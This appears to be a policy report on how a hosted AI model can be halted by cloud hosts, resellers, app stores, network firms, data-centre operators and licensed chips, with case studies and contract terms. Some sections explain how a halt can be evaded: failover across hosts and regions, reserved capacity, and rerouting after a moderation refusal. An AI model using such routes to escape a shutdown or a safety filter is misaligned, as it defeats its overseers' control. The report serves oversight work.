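Microsoft monitors the use of its OpenAI models more selectively. Filters check prompts and answers in real time, and separate software looks for signs of repeated abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's conversations, which another AI model reviews by default and Microsoft employees review if necessary. Employees need a manager's approval to open the stored text, which OpenAI does not receive.

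Microsoft allows some customers to opt out of storage and human review. Automated checks continue, and if they suggest severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again. A customer who refuses is more likely to have their service slowed or their account suspended.

Anthropic does the safety review for Claude in Foundry. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged conversations could leave Azure even when a customer had chosen to host there. According to Anthropic's current documentation, flagged content from those customers stays on Azure, where Anthropic can examine it. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic can spot a suspicious account without exporting the conversations.

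### What the contracts allow

AWS's general terms give a customer two business days after notice to remove content that AWS believes is illegal or breaks its rules. If the customer does not remove it, AWS may disable the content, or suspend the service if it cannot disable the content alone. AWS can act without notice if the content is illegal, if it "may disrupt or threaten the Services", or if a government orders it.

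These terms would also apply to a developer that rents servers and stores its weights there, unless it has negotiated its own terms. A developer spending billions of dollars presumably has. If a host suspends a developer, the developer's customers can lose service too. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, allow Anthropic to suspend service if "any vendor suspends or terminates" Anthropic's use of something it needs to provide the service.

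On Bedrock, AWS may suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service. If its software finds a possible violation, AWS can ask the customer for information and suspend access if the customer doesn't reply, even if no rule was broken. AWS sends these questions to the email address on the account, so a company that doesn't check that address could lose access to its model.

Google can suspend an entire project, the unit into which its cloud customers group their work. According to Google Cloud, a suspension shuts down the project's existing workloads, and the owners learn of it by email. A customer that runs its database and website in the same project as Claude could lose all three. A host that can block a single model can cause less disruption, if its staff choose that option.

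A cloud host can easily close a storefront that sells access to a model. AWS may "change, deprecate or discontinue" Claude Platform on AWS at any time, and promises notice only "where practicable under the circumstances". If AWS discontinued it, Anthropic would lose a sales channel, but its servers would keep running.

Anthropic's terms with Bedrock customers, dated August 2025, set different rules for ending a contract and suspending access. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience. It can end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. It can suspend access without advance notice in several situations:

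- there is "a risk to or attack on" its services
- the customer or its users break the rules
- the law prohibits the service, or would make it materially more expensive to provide
- a supplier cuts Anthropic off

None of these grounds clearly covers a model that turns out to be dangerous when its customers have done nothing wrong. Anthropic could argue that such a model is a risk to its services, but the wording fits a cyberattack or a technical fault better. The legal ground easily covers a government order. The terms bind only Anthropic and the customer. Whether AWS must act on a request from Anthropic, and how quickly, depends on the contract between the two companies.

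Planned retirement is much slower. Models that launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, including Fable 5, stay there for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. For newer models, AWS gives six months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model, according to its *Model lifecycle*. Google Cloud will not retire Fable 5 before 8 June 2027. Anthropic sets the retirement dates for Claude models in Foundry, but lets partners set the dates on platforms they operate.

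These promises evidently don't prevent an emergency halt, since AWS revoked access to Fable 5 three days after launching it. AWS's current policy explicitly allows for such cases in one entry, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's retirement schedule on Bedrock, including its exceptions for safety and compliance. Similar wording for other models would leave fewer legal questions to settle during an incident.

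### Halts that hosts made on their own judgement

Microsoft's best-documented halt affected an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

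Microsoft decided 41 days after the review began and 50 days after the first article. Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content, out of respect for its privacy. This probably slowed the review. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, so the customer seems to have had time to save its data before Microsoft acted.

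AWS moved faster against Parler, a social network that rented servers from it. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS gave Parler about a day's notice before suspending its account, though it had been sending the company examples of violent posts for several weeks. Parler returned the next month with another hosting company. An AI developer would find it harder to switch hosts because it needs large numbers of scarce processors, but one that already rents from several clouds could keep part of its service running.

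Google has suspended AI users to protect its capacity. In February 2026 it cut off many people who had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to its coding platform Antigravity, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. They were using the connection to get cheap access to Gemini models, which strained the service. Tech Digest reported that Google blocked access without warning. Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so it needed nobody else's consent, and the users' breach of its terms gave it a reason to act.

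Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* mentions that Microsoft also limited access to Fable 5 over Anthropic's retention policy, but doesn't specify whose access. Amazon kept selling Fable 5 until Anthropic asked for its removal, even though Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned US officials about the model.

In the Israeli, Parler and Antigravity cases, the host acted against particular customers and could accuse them of breaking a rule. Removing a frontier model from every customer would be a harder decision, because the host would lose revenue, anger customers who had done nothing wrong and damage its relationship with the developer. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a host would withdraw a model it considered dangerous.

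### Why a withdrawal may miss some copies

A host that agrees to withdraw a model still has to find every copy and every route to it. Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, each with its own data centres and endpoints. AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and opened it gradually to more accounts. To withdraw a model partway through such a launch, the host has to remove access from the regions and accounts that already have it and cancel the rest of the automated rollout, which could otherwise give new customers access after the halt.

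Bedrock offers a global version of Fable 5 that can process a request in a different region from the one where it arrived. If AWS stopped only the copies in Stockholm, a customer there could still receive answers from servers in Virginia. Foundry's "Global" option for OpenAI models works similarly, while its "Data Zone" option processes requests only within the United States or the European Union. An order to halt a model in one country has to specify whether it covers the users there, the servers there or both.

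A region can have more than one endpoint for the same model. Bedrock customers could reach Fable 5 through two, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`, which write to separate activity logs. InfoQ warned that security software watching only the ordinary Bedrock log would miss changes made through the other endpoint. To confirm a halt, an operator has to check both endpoints.

Halting a model also means stopping the copies that run on reserved capacity. Customers with heavy or urgent workloads can pay for a fixed amount of processing power instead of sharing it with other customers. AWS does not let them cancel early. During a planned retirement, it stops selling reserved capacity for the old model but lets existing customers use theirs until the end date. In an emergency, a developer would need AWS to stop these customers' service at the same time as the shared service. AWS allows customers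 to request credit for periods when a service they paid for was unavailable, so the financial cost need not delay the shutdown.

AWS removes a retired model from every region on its end date, except for customers who have a private arrangement with the developer for continued access. Before that date, removal from the catalogue mainly affects new customers, who can no longer adopt the model. Existing customers may keep using it as long as they don't leave it idle for more than 15 days. A developer that asks a host to "remove" a model should therefore specify that it wants running copies stopped.

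Copies for governments are the hardest to halt. Cloud companies run separate regions for public agencies, with their own accounts and staff, and some of these regions are not connected to the internet. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. A central configuration change cannot spread automatically to such a system, so someone with access has to halt the model there. The agency may have a contract or a legal order that entitles it to refuse. Anthropic similarly had no control over the Department of War's copies of Claude Gov.

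## Resellers, routing services, applications and app stores

The company behind a coding tool, workplace chat service or phone app can quickly stop its users from reaching a model through its product. But it doesn't run the model, so they can often reach it another way.

| Party | What it can halt | Who loses access | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing service, which offers many companies' models through one connection | One model, one host or one customer | Its own customers | Direct accounts with the developer or a host |
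| Application built on a model, such as a coding tool | The model as an option in that product | All or some of the product's users | The model in other products |
| Corporate gateway, through which an employer sends its staff's requests | Any model on its list | Staff who use the gateway | Personal accounts |
| App store | New downloads of an app | People who have not installed it | Installed copies, the website and programmatic access |
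| Network firm that carries traffic to a website | All traffic to that site | Everyone who uses that web address | Routes that avoid the firm |

### Why a reseller's halt is fast but narrow

A routing service keeps a list of models and the hosts that offer them, and its staff can halt a model by deactivating its entry. LLM Gateway suspended Claude Fable 5 "effective immediately", according to its notice *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*. The suspension covered both of its routes to the model, through Anthropic and through Amazon Bedrock. Requests for the model then returned an error, and the routing software no longer substituted it for other models. The company attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. The notice is undated and doesn't mention the US government's order. Customers could still get the model through their own accounts with Anthropic or AWS, as long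 as those companies were offering it.

A reseller may also be unable to stop an answer that a host has already begun. OpenRouter, a larger routing service, warns that Bedrock, Google, Mistral and the AI host Groq do not support cancelling an answer partway. If the customer disconnects or the reseller cuts them off, delivery stops, but the model keeps generating until the answer is complete and the host keeps charging.

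A routing service can also halt many models at once by accident. In August 2025, a database failure took OpenRouter's routing down for about 50 minutes. Customers who relied only on OpenRouter lost access to every model it offered, although the hosts' servers did not depend on its database.

### How automatic substitution works

Routing services sell reliability, so they try to keep requests succeeding when a model or host stops answering. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* and the company's guide to failover describe the following steps:

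1. OpenRouter takes the hosts that offer the requested model and drops any that the customer has excluded.
2. It puts hosts with significant outages in the last 30 seconds at the back of the queue. Among the others it favours low prices, weighting each host by one divided by the square of its price. A host that charges $1 is therefore nine times as likely to go first as one that charges $3.
3. If the first host fails or rejects the request because of a rate limit, OpenRouter tries the next host of the same model. It does this by default.
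4. If every host fails, OpenRouter tries the next model on a list that the customer has supplied. Without such a list, the customer gets an error.
5. If the last model on the list also fails, OpenRouter returns that model's error and stops.

Switching to another host can defeat a halt because the customer keeps using the same model, while switching to another model only reduces the disruption. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, so a customer's program can check whether the model has changed.

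OpenRouter lists five hosts for Fable 5: Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS, Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex. Only three companies run the model on these hosts, because Anthropic operates the Azure service and Claude Platform on AWS as well as its own.

| Who halts Fable 5 | What OpenRouter can do | Result for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, on Bedrock only | Send the request to Anthropic or Google | Keeps the model |
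| Anthropic, on everything it runs | Send the request to Bedrock or Google | Keeps the model until those hosts stop too |
| Anthropic, AWS and Google | Try the next model on the customer's list | Loses the model but may keep a working service |

Many OpenRouter customers can use only some of the listed endpoints. OpenRouter states that the Azure, Google and Bedrock endpoints work only for customers who bring a key from their own account with that host. Customers without such a key can switch only between Anthropic's own service and Claude Platform on AWS, and would lose the model if Anthropic stopped its copies. Business customers who require processing in Europe do get a shared Google endpoint. If that endpoint is unavailable, OpenRouter returns an error instead of sending the request outside the region, so it does not route these customers around a halt in Europe.

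Substitution can also weaken a developer's safety filters. OpenRouter tries the next model after a moderation refusal, and its guide suggests using an unfiltered one. A developer might block a dangerous answer from its own model, and the customer's program could get one from a less guarded model seconds later. OpenRouter switches after a refusal only if it arrives as an error. It counts a refusal written in ordinary text as a successful answer.

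Calling a withdrawn model normally returns an error. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, called Fable 5 about once a minute on 12 June 2026 until Anthropic's servers returned a "not found" error with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8. OpenRouter says any error can trigger a switch to another model by default, although its guide excludes malformed requests. A customer who had listed Opus 4.8 as a fallback would probably have moved to it automatically.

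Switching hosts apparently did not get around that withdrawal. AI Pulse, which tested the model every five minutes through both Anthropic and OpenRouter, reported in *Claude Fable 5 Status* that the model remained suspended. AWS had also revoked access on Bedrock, which removed one possible alternative host. A single monitoring page is thin evidence, but the result fits OpenRouter's account of how its system works.

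Customers who don't want their requests rerouted when one company halts a model can restrict those requests to that company. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* gives an example for the company's agent program that limits Claude Fable 5.1 to Anthropic's own service. The restriction still applies when the agent hands work to other agents that use the same model. If Anthropic stopped answering, none of these agents could get Fable 5.1 from Bedrock or Google.

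Companies can run similar software themselves. LiteLLM's *Router* documents a widely used program that spreads requests over several hosts and retries elsewhere when a call fails. In *Load Balancing Fallback*, the IT company Infosys gives an example configuration for a gateway that spreads GPT-4o requests over several Azure deployments, allows three retries, and turns to the cheaper GPT-5 mini if all of them fail. An employer can remove a model from such a gateway for its whole staff, but it should also check the fallback settings, since another entry may still lead to the same model.

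### Anthropic's cut to Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding tool that offered Claude alongside other companies' models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). The cut covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Windsurf could get some capacity for the same models from other hosts, but not enough for all its users. It removed direct access for people on free plans and trials, and warned other users of possible short-term shortages. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users to that model. Free users could still run Claude in Windsurf by entering an API key from their own Anthropic account.

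Anthropic's reasons were mainly commercial. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan cited reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The purchase later fell through, and Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf. By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, all paying Windsurf users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

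Anyone who wanted Claude could still get it through another product. The American Bazaar reported that Ronald Mannak, a startup founder and Windsurf customer, had recently switched to the rival coding tool Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there. Anthropic pointed developers to its own service and to other tools.

Anthropic decided how much capacity to withdraw from Windsurf, which then chose which users would lose access. A developer trying to stop one dangerous customer of a reseller therefore can't rely on a general cut in supply, because the reseller might keep serving that customer and drop others. Windsurf also replaced part of the lost supply with copies of the same models on other hosts. That was reasonable in a commercial dispute, but in a safety emergency it would have undone part of the halt, and the developer would have had to ask those hosts to cut off the reseller too.

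### What removal from an app store ends

When Apple or Google removes an app from its store, people can no longer install it from there, and existing users normally stop getting updates. Copies already on phones keep working, because they send requests straight to the app operator's servers. The website stays open, and other companies' programs can still call the model. Use of the app declines gradually as people change phones or need an update they can't get.

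In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app from South Korean app stores during a privacy investigation. People who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website remained available.

China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. Article 25 requires app stores to check whether these apps have completed their safety assessments and official filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must promptly refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend the service or remove the app. The law firm City-Yuwa has published the full text in Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

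The article sets no deadline in hours or days. It doesn't specify how a store could suspend a service that runs on another company's servers, so suspension may mean only blocking downloads. Ending use on phones that already have the app requires action on the service itself. Article 24 requires the provider to restrict functions or stop the service when it discovers a major safety risk. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can order it to stop.

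These rules leave out most uses of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that work assistants, customer service and question answering are excluded unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A Chinese app store would therefore have no duty under Article 25 to check an ordinary coding assistant, however capable the model behind it. The firm also thinks the measures are unlikely to reach providers outside China.

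Three large Chinese companies withdrew companion chatbots themselves around the date the measures took effect. Tencent removed them from its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba scheduled their removals for 15 July, according to Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*. An operator can disable a feature in installed apps by switching it off on its own servers, leaving the rest of the app working, while an app store can only offer or withhold the whole app.

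### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Network firms can make a model's website unreachable while the model keeps running. Cloudflare's servers receive visitors' requests for its customers' websites, filter out attacks and pass on the rest. Its network supports about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

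On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed on servers across the network (Cloudflare, 2025). ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on independent monitoring, found that visitors could still connect to Cloudflare's servers but received error messages from them.

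| Time (UTC) | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors began to see errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detected the problem |
| 14:24 | Engineers stopped distributing the faulty file and finished testing an older one |
| 14:30 | The older file was in place worldwide, and most traffic flowed again |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recovered |

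The outage affected some routes to the models but not others. According to OpenAI (2025), people could not reliably open the ChatGPT and Sora websites between about 11:30 and 14:40 UTC, but the mobile apps and programmatic access kept working. Its backend servers also stayed healthy. Anthropic's notice that day, preserved in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), lists only the claude.ai website as affected, from 12:03 to 15:20. A business that called either company's models from its own software might not have noticed the outage.

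Anthropic needed time to find out that the fault was outside its own systems. It announced a fix at 12:20 but did not attribute the problem to an outside supplier until 14:15. Cloudflare's own engineers first suspected an attack. Their systems produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing.

A similar but shorter failure followed on 5 December. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes it to an unnamed upstream provider and again lists only the website as affected. Anthropic opened the incident at 09:02 UTC and closed it at 09:33.

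The November repair gives a rough idea of how quickly a network firm could block a site on purpose. Once Cloudflare's engineers had a file they trusted, they needed about six minutes to put it in place worldwide. A deliberate block might spread as fast, and it would affect everyone who used that web address. (Governments can order internet providers to impose a similar block within one country.)

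The developer could move its website to another network firm if it still controlled its settings. During the November outage, most Cloudflare customers who were not already logged in could not reach their control panels, because the login page depended on the same failing systems. Cloudflare has since promised more "global kill switches" for its own features, which would let its engineers turn off a faulty component without waiting to repair it.

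## Data centres, processors and electricity

A hosted model stops answering if its servers lose power or their network connection. The data-centre operator can usually cut both without logging in to any server. But the operator can rarely halt just one model this way, and large services run from several buildings, so cutting off one building may not stop them.

### Who owns what in a data centre

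Some technology companies own everything at a site, from the land to the model. AI developers rent much of their computing capacity, and each layer of a site can then have a different owner.

| Layer | Who may own it | What the owner can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A utility, or a company with generators on the site | Electricity to the whole site |
| Building, cooling and cabling | A specialist landlord, a cloud host or the developer | A hall, a row of servers or a tenant's cables |
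| Servers and processors | A cloud host, the developer or a leasing company | Individual machines |
| Cloud software | A cloud host | A customer's account or group of machines |
| Model | The developer | Copies of that model |

At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the data-centre company Crusoe built the halls, Oracle supplied the servers and cloud software, and OpenAI uses them for its models.

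A data centre's owner may compete with its tenant. SpaceX, whose AI division develops the Grok models, rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. It can now physically halt part of Anthropic's service, though it would need Anthropic to tell it which models run on which machines.

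### What an operator can see

The operator of a building measures how much electricity each hall draws, how much heat the cooling system removes and how much data passes through the network connections. Encryption normally hides the content of that data. A cloud host that also owns the servers knows more, including how many processors a customer uses, for how long and how they are linked.

Power draw, network traffic and processor activity can reveal the kind of work a customer is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using these signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. A landlord that supplies only the building lacks the signals that come from inside the servers. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work.

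Power use alone is a much cruder guide to whether a data centre is training AI. The language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, and a climate simulation could draw the same amount. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection misidentifies other work as AI training.

Telling two models apart is harder than recognising AI training. If a tenant replaces one version of a model with another on the same servers, the electricity meter may show almost no change. The tenant's orchestration software can also move a model to different machines within minutes. An operator that wants to halt one model must therefore get current information from the tenant or stop everything the tenant runs there.

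### Disconnecting, shutting down and cutting power

Operators rarely publish how long a physical halt takes. These are rough estimates for a site that has prepared, counted from the moment of decision:

| Control | Time | Likely damage | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the network | Seconds to minutes | Broken answers; logs stop reaching other sites | Unaffected if they have separate connections |
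| Shut servers down in order | Ten minutes to an hour | Little | Unaffected if the servers are separate |
| Cut power to a hall | Seconds to minutes | Lost log entries, damaged files, some failed equipment | Everyone in the hall loses service |

Engineers can disconnect a tenant by disabling its ports on a router, or staff can unplug its cables. They have to find every connection, including backup lines and private links to the tenant's other sites. Users then lose access, but copies of the model stay in memory, and a job that needs nothing from outside the building keeps running. Disconnection is a sensible first step when investigators want to examine the machines, because it leaves the evidence on them intact.

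In an orderly shutdown, each server finishes writing its files and then switches off. Storage servers go last because the others are still saving data to them. A landlord usually has no passwords for a tenant's machines, so it needs the tenant or the cloud host to shut them down this way. If they refuse, the landlord can still disconnect the cables and switch off the circuit breakers.

Opening a breaker takes less than a second, but disconnecting the utility supply normally switches the site to batteries, which last a few minutes, long enough for generators to start. To stop the servers, staff have to cut the supply between the batteries and the hall. The cooling should keep running until the servers are off, since densely packed AI processors overheat quickly without it.

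A sudden power cut erases any data the servers have not saved, possibly including log entries that would explain an incident. It harms training more than inference, because servers can reload a finished model's weights from storage. When SpaceX's first data centres were new, frequent power failures delayed researchers for hours and lost them some training progress, according to 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

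### What leases allow

Standard leases for data-centre space usually let the landlord suspend a tenant who doesn't pay, after a notice period of days or weeks. They commonly allow faster action if the tenant's equipment endangers the building or other customers, for example by creating a fire hazard, or if the law requires it. A dangerous model running on safe, fully paid-for equipment may not give the landlord grounds for suspension unless the lease also covers harmful use of the servers.

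The largest AI leases are individually negotiated and mostly confidential. A landlord that cuts off a tenant without grounds in the contract risks losing rent and owing compensation. At the reported price of Colossus 1, one day's rent is about $42 million. A landlord would therefore want a clear clause or a government order before acting, and the legal review could easily take longer than disconnecting the power.

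A lease could reduce this delay by requiring the landlord to disconnect named equipment when the developer asks. This would help if the developer's own controls failed, but not if the developer refused to halt the model.

### Why losing one site rarely ends a service

Large developers spread a model over several sites and use failover between them. Suppose ten equal sites together have 1.3 times the capacity that users need at the busiest hour. Each site can then handle 13% of peak demand:

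Capacity left = (10 − sites lost) × 13% of peak demand

| Sites lost | Capacity left, as a share of peak demand | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117% | Nothing |
| 2 | 104% | Nothing, or slightly slower answers |
| 3 | 91% | 9% of requests wait or fail |
| 5 | 65% | 35% of requests wait or fail |
| 9 | 13% | 87% of requests wait or fail |
| 10 | 0% | The service ends |

At peak demand, two of the ten sites can fail without users losing service, but the failure of a third site causes a shortage. The service ends only if all ten fail. At night, when demand might fall to half its peak, four sites could serve everyone. The developer could also ration capacity during a shortage, for instance by turning away free users first, so its most important customers might notice nothing until very few sites remained.

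The calculation assumes that every site holds the model's weights and that the gateway can send any request to any site. If a developer runs a new model at only two of its ten sites, stopping those two halts the model. A failure in software that all the sites share can also interrupt the service everywhere, even if every site still has power.

Both kinds of failure occurred on the morning of 3 September 2026. An outage at SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, disrupted some Grok services for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error, which kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for 34 minutes. Claude returned more errors than usual because of what Anthropic called an infrastructure issue. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three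 services to go down at once, according to Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026).

According to 杨, construction work disrupted a power line at Memphis, and SpaceX said the failure also affected companies that rent computing power from it, including Anthropic and Google. This may explain some of Claude's errors, but Xinhua reported the next day that nobody had confirmed a common cause for the three companies' outages. Claude's higher error rate would be consistent with its service losing one large site but still having others.

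SpaceX's first two data centres opened with far less backup equipment than those of the big cloud companies, so one broken part could bring down a whole cluster. The company is now adding backup power and cooling. This should make accidental halts rarer, but it will also make cutting the utility supply a less effective way to halt a model.

### What other outages show

Fires and power failures at data centres have doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. Several recent incidents show how much of a service can keep running when one site loses equipment or power.

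| Date | Place | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | Faulty software for managing network addresses | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| June 2026 | A data centre in Delhi that Google used | Fire | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Google Cloud, Netherlands | Power and cooling failure | 14 hours 55 minutes |
| October 2026 | Google Cloud, London | Cable fault and faulty power controls | About 6 hours |

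The Virginia failure began late on 19 October, Pacific time, and ended the next afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. InfoQ (2025) traces the problem to a hidden defect in the automated system that tells programs where to find the database on the network. Customers also had trouble starting new servers. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists the companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, among those that reported disruptions.

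OpenAI did not announce its large contract to run AI work on AWS until the following month, so the fault probably reached ChatGPT through a supporting service, such as a login or payment system, rather than through the servers running the model. A halt at one host can interrupt an application whose model runs somewhere else. The outage is weaker evidence about shutting down a whole site, because a software fault caused it and the buildings did not lose power.

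The Delhi fire gives more direct evidence. Safety systems shut down network equipment in a building run by another company, and Google rerouted its traffic through other facilities. The Pioneer's *Google Cloud services hit by disruptions after fire at Delhi data centre* (2026) reports that users in Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai had slower and less reliable connections but did not lose service completely. It does not name any AI service that failed. ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC* (2026) attributes the fire to lithium batteries and reports damage to several tenants.

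A company with no usable copy of its data elsewhere can suffer much more. The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026) describes a company that feared losing more than 20 years of business data after a data-centre fire in India. Deliberately cutting power would do less harm than a fire, but the operator would face the same problem with tenants who keep everything in one building.

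In London, an underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of the region's three zones, which are separate groups of data-centre equipment. Misconfigured control equipment then helped cause a six-hour disruption, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The Dutch failure, which ServerNews reported in July, also affected a single zone. Such incidents give an idea of how long a site can take to recover after suddenly losing power, even when its owner wants it back as soon as possible.

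Military attacks have caused more lasting damage. In March 2026, drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Customers moved their work to other AWS data centres, so destroying equipment did not necessarily end the services that ran on it.

### When utilities can cut off a data centre

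Grid operators sometimes have to disconnect customers because demand exceeds supply and the whole network could collapse. Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) extends this practice to new data centres and other sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. It provides for three kinds of reduction:

- In a grid emergency, utilities can cut power to large sites that connected after 31 December 2025. These sites have to install any equipment needed for this before they connect.
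- ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, can have a large site with substantial backup generation either switch to its generators or reduce its demand.
- ERCOT can pay sites that volunteer to use less power during shortages, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The law gives utilities a practical means of disconnecting a large data centre to save electricity during a shortage, and service can resume when the shortage ends. It does not authorise officials to disconnect a site on the grounds that its model is dangerous. Perez proposes an emergency power to halt AI at the infrastructure level, and a British proposal would let the government order data centres to shut down.

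The Texas law also does not require an operator to stop any particular model. A 200-megawatt site that has to cut its demand by 60 megawatts could pause its training work and keep answering every user's request. If the site has enough generators, it can disconnect from the grid without stopping anything. Diesel supplies commonly last a day or two, and deliveries can extend that.

Some AI sites produce much of their own electricity from the start. Dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of SpaceX's AI business, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026). To halt such a site by cutting its energy supply, authorities would have to shut down the turbines or cut off their gas, as well as disconnect the site from the grid.

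Disconnecting many large sites at once can also endanger the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act to control the voltage. A grid operator would therefore want to stagger a wide shutdown, which would make it take longer.

### Processors that need a licence to run

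Some researchers want to build the halt into the processor itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes AI chips that stop unless an outside authority regularly renews their permission to run. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control an essential part of the chip. They would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and its part of the chip does not work.
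2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing a licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. To bypass the system, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project with about $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a government with physical access to the chips is a more ambitious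 goal.

The authority halts a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Petrie chose this method because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded place. The halt is slow because a chip can keep running until its licence runs out, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work. If a licence covers seven days at full speed, a chip that renewed just before the decision to halt it could run for another week, or for two weeks at half speed, because the licence limits operations rather than time.

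A power cut would make this halt faster. The allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, so the owner would need a new licence to resume work. The earlier design in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) would not guarantee this, because chips could store several unused licences in permanent memory. Petrie intended that version to be ready within a year, ideally as an update to the built-in software of chips already sold.

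A licence of this kind covers the whole chip, so refusing to renew it would stop every model running on it, including harmless ones. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that this is too drastic for many threats and proposes slowing AI work by degrees instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip that runs at reduced capacity after its licence expires. Petrie suggests that later designs could license only particular weights, which would let an authority halt one model and leave the others running.

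No AI processor that requires such renewals appears to be in commercial use. In April 2026, Ansari classed built-in off-switches as plausible technology without working prototypes. The closest product he discusses is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock extra features on Intel's processors. Nvidia's H100 can already verify its own software and prove its identity to another computer, and a licensing system could build on those functions. But Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips do not have off-switches and should not have them.

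Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the most demanding mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work had begun in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep working outside the system during the transition. A developer with enough older chips could move a model to them.

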